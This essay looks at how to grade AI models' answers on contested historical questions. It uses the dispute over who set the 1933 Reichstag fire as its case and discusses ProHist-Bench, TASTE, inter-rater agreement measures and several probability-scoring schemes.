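After the war, Göring denied knowing anything about the Reichstag fire. General Franz Halder swore that Göring had boasted over a birthday lunch of setting it himself. Hans Gisevius, who had worked for the Berlin political police in 1933, linked the SA to the fire in his memoirs. His former chief, Rudolf Diels, gave different accounts at different times. A research report in APuZ (1956), a German political supplement, called it irrefutably certain that Göring had known about the arson.

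Within a decade, most historians believed the opposite. In magazine articles from 1959 and a book in 1962, Tobias argued that van der Lubbe had acted alone and that the fire had surprised Hitler. He dismissed the insiders' stories and attacked the experts who had examined the building in 1933 and concluded that somebody had used chemicals to spread the fire. He persuaded the British historians A. J. P. Taylor and Alan Bullock, who had both blamed the Nazis. He also persuaded Hans Mommsen, whose article *Der Reichstagsbrand und seine politischen Folgen* (1964) won over many German academics.

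Nathans (2017), in *The Reichstag Fire and the Politics of History*, suggests two reasons why Tobias convinced the British historians, neither of which is evidence about who set the fire. Soviet-bloc historians, who had a record of falsifying history, loudly supported the rival theory. Tobias also seemed even-handed, because he rejected both the Nazi story and the Communist one.

The American historian Benjamin Hett reopened the case in *Burning the Reichstag* (2014). He is more confident in one of his two claims than in the other, as he explains in *This Story Is about Something Fundamental* (Hett, 2015). Van der Lubbe had less than twenty minutes, and Hett considers it proved beyond reasonable doubt that one man with his equipment couldn't have caused the fire in the chamber in that time. This claim relies heavily on fire experts, who examined the evidence in 1933 and again from the 1970s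 onwards. Hett considers it only more likely than not that a group of storm troopers set the fire.

Hett also suspected that Tobias had begun his research on official orders. After Hett's book came out, archivists found a 1963 memorandum in which Tobias told his superiors that he had. Senior officials had asked him to look into the past of Lower Saxony's criminal police chief, whom the press had accused of failing to investigate Nazi suspects in 1933. The memorandum supports Hett's suspicion about Tobias's motive, but Tobias could still be right about the fire even if he wanted to clear the police chief.

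Richard Evans, who had checked David Irving's footnotes, was unconvinced by Hett's book. He opened his review in the London Review of Books by remarking that "conspiracy theories cluster around violent and unexpected political events". Hett later complained on History News Network that supporters of the lone-culprit theory showed little interest in Tobias's papers.

In July 2019 a German newspaper group published a 1955 affidavit, which DW reports came from a court archive in Hanover. In it Hans-Martin Lennings, a former SA man, swore that he had driven van der Lubbe to the Reichstag on the night of the fire. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Newly discovered account of 1933 Reichstag fire casts doubt on Nazi narrative*, he said the building was already burning when they arrived. The court confirmed that the document was authentic, according to The Jewish Independent (2019), but this shows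 only that Lennings swore to the story. Admitting his own part in a crime makes his account more credible, but he did so 22 years after the fire, when stories of SA involvement had long been in print.

### Which parts have an agreed answer

| Claim | What historians think |
|---|---|
| Van der Lubbe was in the building during the fire | Agreed |
| The Nazis used the fire to suspend civil liberties | Agreed |
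| The Communist leadership ordered the fire | Tobias and Hett both reject this |
| Van der Lubbe alone caused the fire in the chamber | In dispute; most have said yes since the 1960s |
| Storm troopers took part | In dispute; Hett thinks it more likely than not |
| Hitler knew beforehand | Tobias says no; Hett is cautious |

The majority view among historians is an unreliable answer key for the disputed claims, because it changed between 1956 and 1970 without a decisive document. Whichever theory is right, a key based on the consensus would have been wrong in one of those years.

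The consensus also fits poorly with Tucker's conditions, which require a large, varied and uncoerced group. Taylor, Bullock and Mommsen didn't reach their conclusion independently, since all three followed Tobias. In 1962 the Munich institute where Mommsen worked cancelled an article critical of Tobias and forbade its author to publish it elsewhere. A few months earlier, Tobias had written to a magazine editor that the institute's director was hiding his former Nazi Party membership, and that this could be used to pressure him. Nathans finds Hett has shown that Tobias considered blackmail, but not that he carried it out or that the director gave in. Later supporters of the lone-culprit theory had much more material, so their agreement may count for more.

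### A history benchmark that leaves out the contested questions

Gao and colleagues made the most thorough attempt so far to have historians write the marking criteria for a history test. Their benchmark, ProHist-Bench, has 400 questions on the Chinese imperial examinations. Of these, 90 ask for the meaning of a term, 150 ask for facts, 120 test historical reasoning, and 40 ask the model to write an essay as a candidate of the period. Six historians wrote 100 questions each. At least one other historian reviewed each question, and a senior colleague settled disagreements.

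The historians also wrote 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 for each question. A criterion is worth between one and five points. Penalties include five points for inventing a source and three for converting a Chinese date wrongly. The score is the points earned, minus penalties, as a percentage of the points available, and it can't fall below zero. These are the scores of all 18 models on the 360 questions other than the essays:

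| Model | Score | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 28.1 | o3 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.9 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Thinking | 26.7 | Qwen3-32B Thinking | 13.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.6 Thinking | 24.3 | Qwen3-14B Thinking | 11.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.8 | GPT-5.2 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.8 | gpt-oss-120b | 10.8 |
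| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 18.7 | Llama 4 Scout | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 17.7 | gpt-oss-20b | failed |

The order at the top is uncertain, because the paper's detailed results list Gemini 3 Pro at 29.3 instead of 26.7, which would put it first. Newer models have since replaced all of these. On the essays, Qwen3-Max scored highest, at 87.1, while some models scored zero for breaking period rules, such as the ban on writing an emperor's name.

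The low scores don't necessarily mean the models knew little. About 20 history professors and doctoral students took the test, and averaged 29.3 from memory and 60.7 with books. If specialists with books miss two-fifths of the points, some of the criteria probably describe details that one historian considers essential and another would leave out. Instructions to cover who, what, when, where, why and how, and to list rival views, also doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's score to 26.0.

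For disputed history, the main limitation is that the historians discarded the most contested questions, which would probably have included any as contested as who burned the Reichstag. Some academic debates remain, but as questions about who argued what. One asks what scholars have said about the examinations' role in the social changes between the Tang and Song dynasties, and awards five points for naming the Japanese historian Naito Konan and his theory, which a model can do without judging whether he was right.

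Of the 10,891 criteria, 97 (less than 1%) concern combining different scholars' views. Most models met between 2% and 12% of them, and the best met 23%. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a failure to resolve conflicting historical records. But a model meets these criteria by citing recent scholarship and connecting scholars' positions, so it could fail them and still be good at judging which of two witnesses to believe.

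Marking thousands of answers by hand would have taken too long, so the team looked for a model to do it. Historians and six candidate models marked the same 50 answers, criterion by criterion. DeepSeek-R1's marks were closest to the historians', with an average correlation of 0.77, so the team used it to mark the whole benchmark. Because DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the models being tested, and placed second in the main results, another judge should have marked its answers. Ortu and colleagues' judges ranked models differently on official falsehoods, which is a reason to use several judges.

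A correlation also misses some kinds of disagreement. If a judge gave every answer ten points more than the historians did, the correlation would be 1, though every score would be wrong. A correlation of 0.77 is also hard to interpret without knowing how closely two historians' marks would match.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two historians each mark 100 answers about the Reichstag fire, and pass an answer if it treats the fire experts' evidence fairly. These results are invented:

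| | Historian B passes it | Historian B fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Historian A passes it | 80 | 8 |
| Historian A fails it | 8 | 4 |

They agree on 84 answers, which sounds good. But each passes 88% of the answers, so even if they marked at random at that rate, they would both pass 77.4% and both fail 1.4%. They would then agree on about 79 answers by luck. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts this:

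kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.24. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to more than two markers, graded scales and incomplete sets of marks.

Kappa can be low because the historians were careless or because they hold different views. To find out which, examiners could have each historian mark the same answers again a month later, without seeing their earlier marks. Suppose each repeats their own mark on 92 of the 100. If they shared the same views and made slips equally often, they should also agree with each other on about 92. They agree on only 84, which implies that their views differ on about ten answers. (This is more than the gap of eight because a slip can also hide a disagreement.) Clearer instructions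 might prevent the slips, but they won't resolve the differences in views.

Many benchmark designers remove items on which historians disagree. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes at least three experts for each item and excludes items with less than 60% agreement from the main results. This rule needs to specify how agreement is measured. If two of three experts choose the same option, agreement is 67% when measured by the share of experts who chose it, but 33% when measured by pairs, because only one of the three possible pairs agrees. The item would be kept under the first measure and excluded under the second.

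### Experts on research proposals

Research on AI safety has a similar problem, because nobody can look up which of two research plans is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share experienced researchers' preferences between such plans. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

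The 77% figure came only after heavy filtering. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model, with four researchers on each. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Agreement was 53% before the discussions and 49% afterwards, so the discussions didn't bring the group as a whole closer together. Agreement rose from 59% to 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, but these made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. Keeping only pairs of proposals with a large difference in score raised agreement further.

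The filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also selects the easier judgements, much as Gao and colleagues did by discarding contested questions. Even after filtering, most of the other researchers disagreed with the label on 16 of the 92 pairs. A model marked wrong on one of those pairs may have given the answer that most of the experts preferred.

The team recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% the text confused both, in 5% it was unclear how well the proposal answered its prompt, and in 9% one researcher didn't know about earlier work. Better preparation could fix most of these. But in 23% the researchers had different expectations about how the world works, such as whether a technique would still succeed elsewhere, and in 21% they had different views of what makes a proposal valuable. The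 remaining 19% had other causes.

Similarly, historians can fill some gaps in their knowledge of the fire by reading documents they have missed, such as Tobias's 1963 memorandum. But even those who have read it may disagree about how far to trust a fire expert's report, or whether a former Nazi's late confession deserves any weight.

Time pressure probably added to the disagreement. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Historians marking answers about the Reichstag would need much longer.

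TASTE also found that models judging proposals focused on how well each one answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Hiding the prompt raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same prompt. A model judge might likewise favour an answer that confidently names a culprit, because the question asked for one.

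### Four ways to score one answer

Suppose a model reads a dossier on the fire and gives these probabilities:

- 0.98 that van der Lubbe was in the building during the fire;
- 0.03 that the Communist leadership ordered it;
- 0.7 that van der Lubbe alone caused the fire in the chamber.

The answer gives a probability of 0.7 that Marinus van der Lubbe set the Reichstag fire alone. It cites his confession and the agreement of Taylor, Bullock and Mommsen, whom it treats as three independent experts. It warns that Gisevius and Diels had reasons to lie after the war, but it doesn't mention the fire experts or Tobias's official commission.

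The safest method is to score only the settled facts. On the first two claims, the answer's average Brier score is 0.0007, which is nearly perfect, but it would be the same if the answer had put the third claim at 0.01 or 0.99. A model that hedges everything would score worse, since answering 0.5 to both settled claims gives 0.25. But a model can still score well by getting the agreed facts right and guessing wildly about the disputed claim, which is the one people want to know about.

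Examiners could instead survey specialists and reward answers close to theirs. Suppose 14 of 20 historians give the lone-culprit claim a probability of 0.9 and six give it 0.1. Examiners might score a model by the average squared difference between its probability and each historian's, so that lower scores are better. The best possible score is 0.134, for a probability of 0.66, which none of the historians holds. The sample answer's 0.7 scores 0.136, although the answer reached 0.7 by counting one argument three times. An unexplained 0.5 scores 0.160, which is better than the majority's 0.9 (0.192) and the minority's 0.1 (0.448). This method therefore rewards copying the consensus and hedging, and it gives dissenters the worst score even if later evidence proves them right.

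*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares whole groups of answers instead of single ones. Its researchers collected more than 90,000 research proposals from language models and measured how closely they matched human researchers' papers and how varied they were. They used the similarity among the human papers as the benchmark for both measures. Using this method for the fire would stop a model from scoring well by always giving the average. But a model that answered 0.9 in 70% of runs and 0.1 in the rest would match the 20 historians perfectly, and the person asking would get one view or the other by chance. A survey is more useful for grading answers to a separate question, such as what share of specialists accept the lone-culprit theory.

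A third option is to give marks for method, whatever the conclusion. The sample answer would earn marks for examining the motives of Gisevius and Diels, and lose them for treating Taylor, Bullock and Mommsen as independent. This is fairer than either of the other options. But an answer could get full marks by listing every witness's motive and every missing record, then giving every claim a probability of 0.5. A well-crafted argument for a false conclusion could also get full marks, as the Polish essay marks showed.

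The examiner's own view can also influence which methods earn marks. Hett stresses that former Nazis developed the lone-culprit account, so he might penalise an answer that doesn't mention this. Evans has written that the policemen's involvement in war crimes was irrelevant to the fire, so he might penalise an answer that mentions it.

Rival historians could therefore agree on the criteria before anyone sees an answer. Supporters of both theories might accept that a good answer must discuss the fire experts' findings and the objections to them, explain when and why Diels changed his story, and avoid counting Tobias's followers as independent witnesses. The sample answer would fail all three criteria. An answer that only cited the consensus, or gave 0.5 without discussing the evidence, would also fail.

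This method has weaknesses. Rivals may agree only on criteria too bland to be useful, and nobody will defend a theory that neither side holds. If they also set an acceptable range for the probability, the range might have to run from 0.1 to 0.9, and a model could hedge anywhere inside it. Rivals may also refuse to work together. A journal invited Evans to respond to Hett's 2015 article, and according to Hett, Evans declined.

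Historians who can't agree on a probability might still agree on how much a new document should change it. Examiners could withhold the affidavit of Lennings, a former storm trooper, from the dossier, ask the model for a probability, then show it the affidavit and ask again. Suppose both sides accept that the affidavit is between one and five times as likely to exist if storm troopers took part as if van der Lubbe acted alone. If those are the only two possibilities, a model that started at 0.7 for van der Lubbe acting alone should then answer between 0.32 and 0.7. A historian who started at 0.9 should end between 0.64 and 0.9, and one who started at 0.1 should end between 0.02 and 0.1. A model that moved from 0.7 to either 0.8 or 0.1 would be wrong by both sides' standards.
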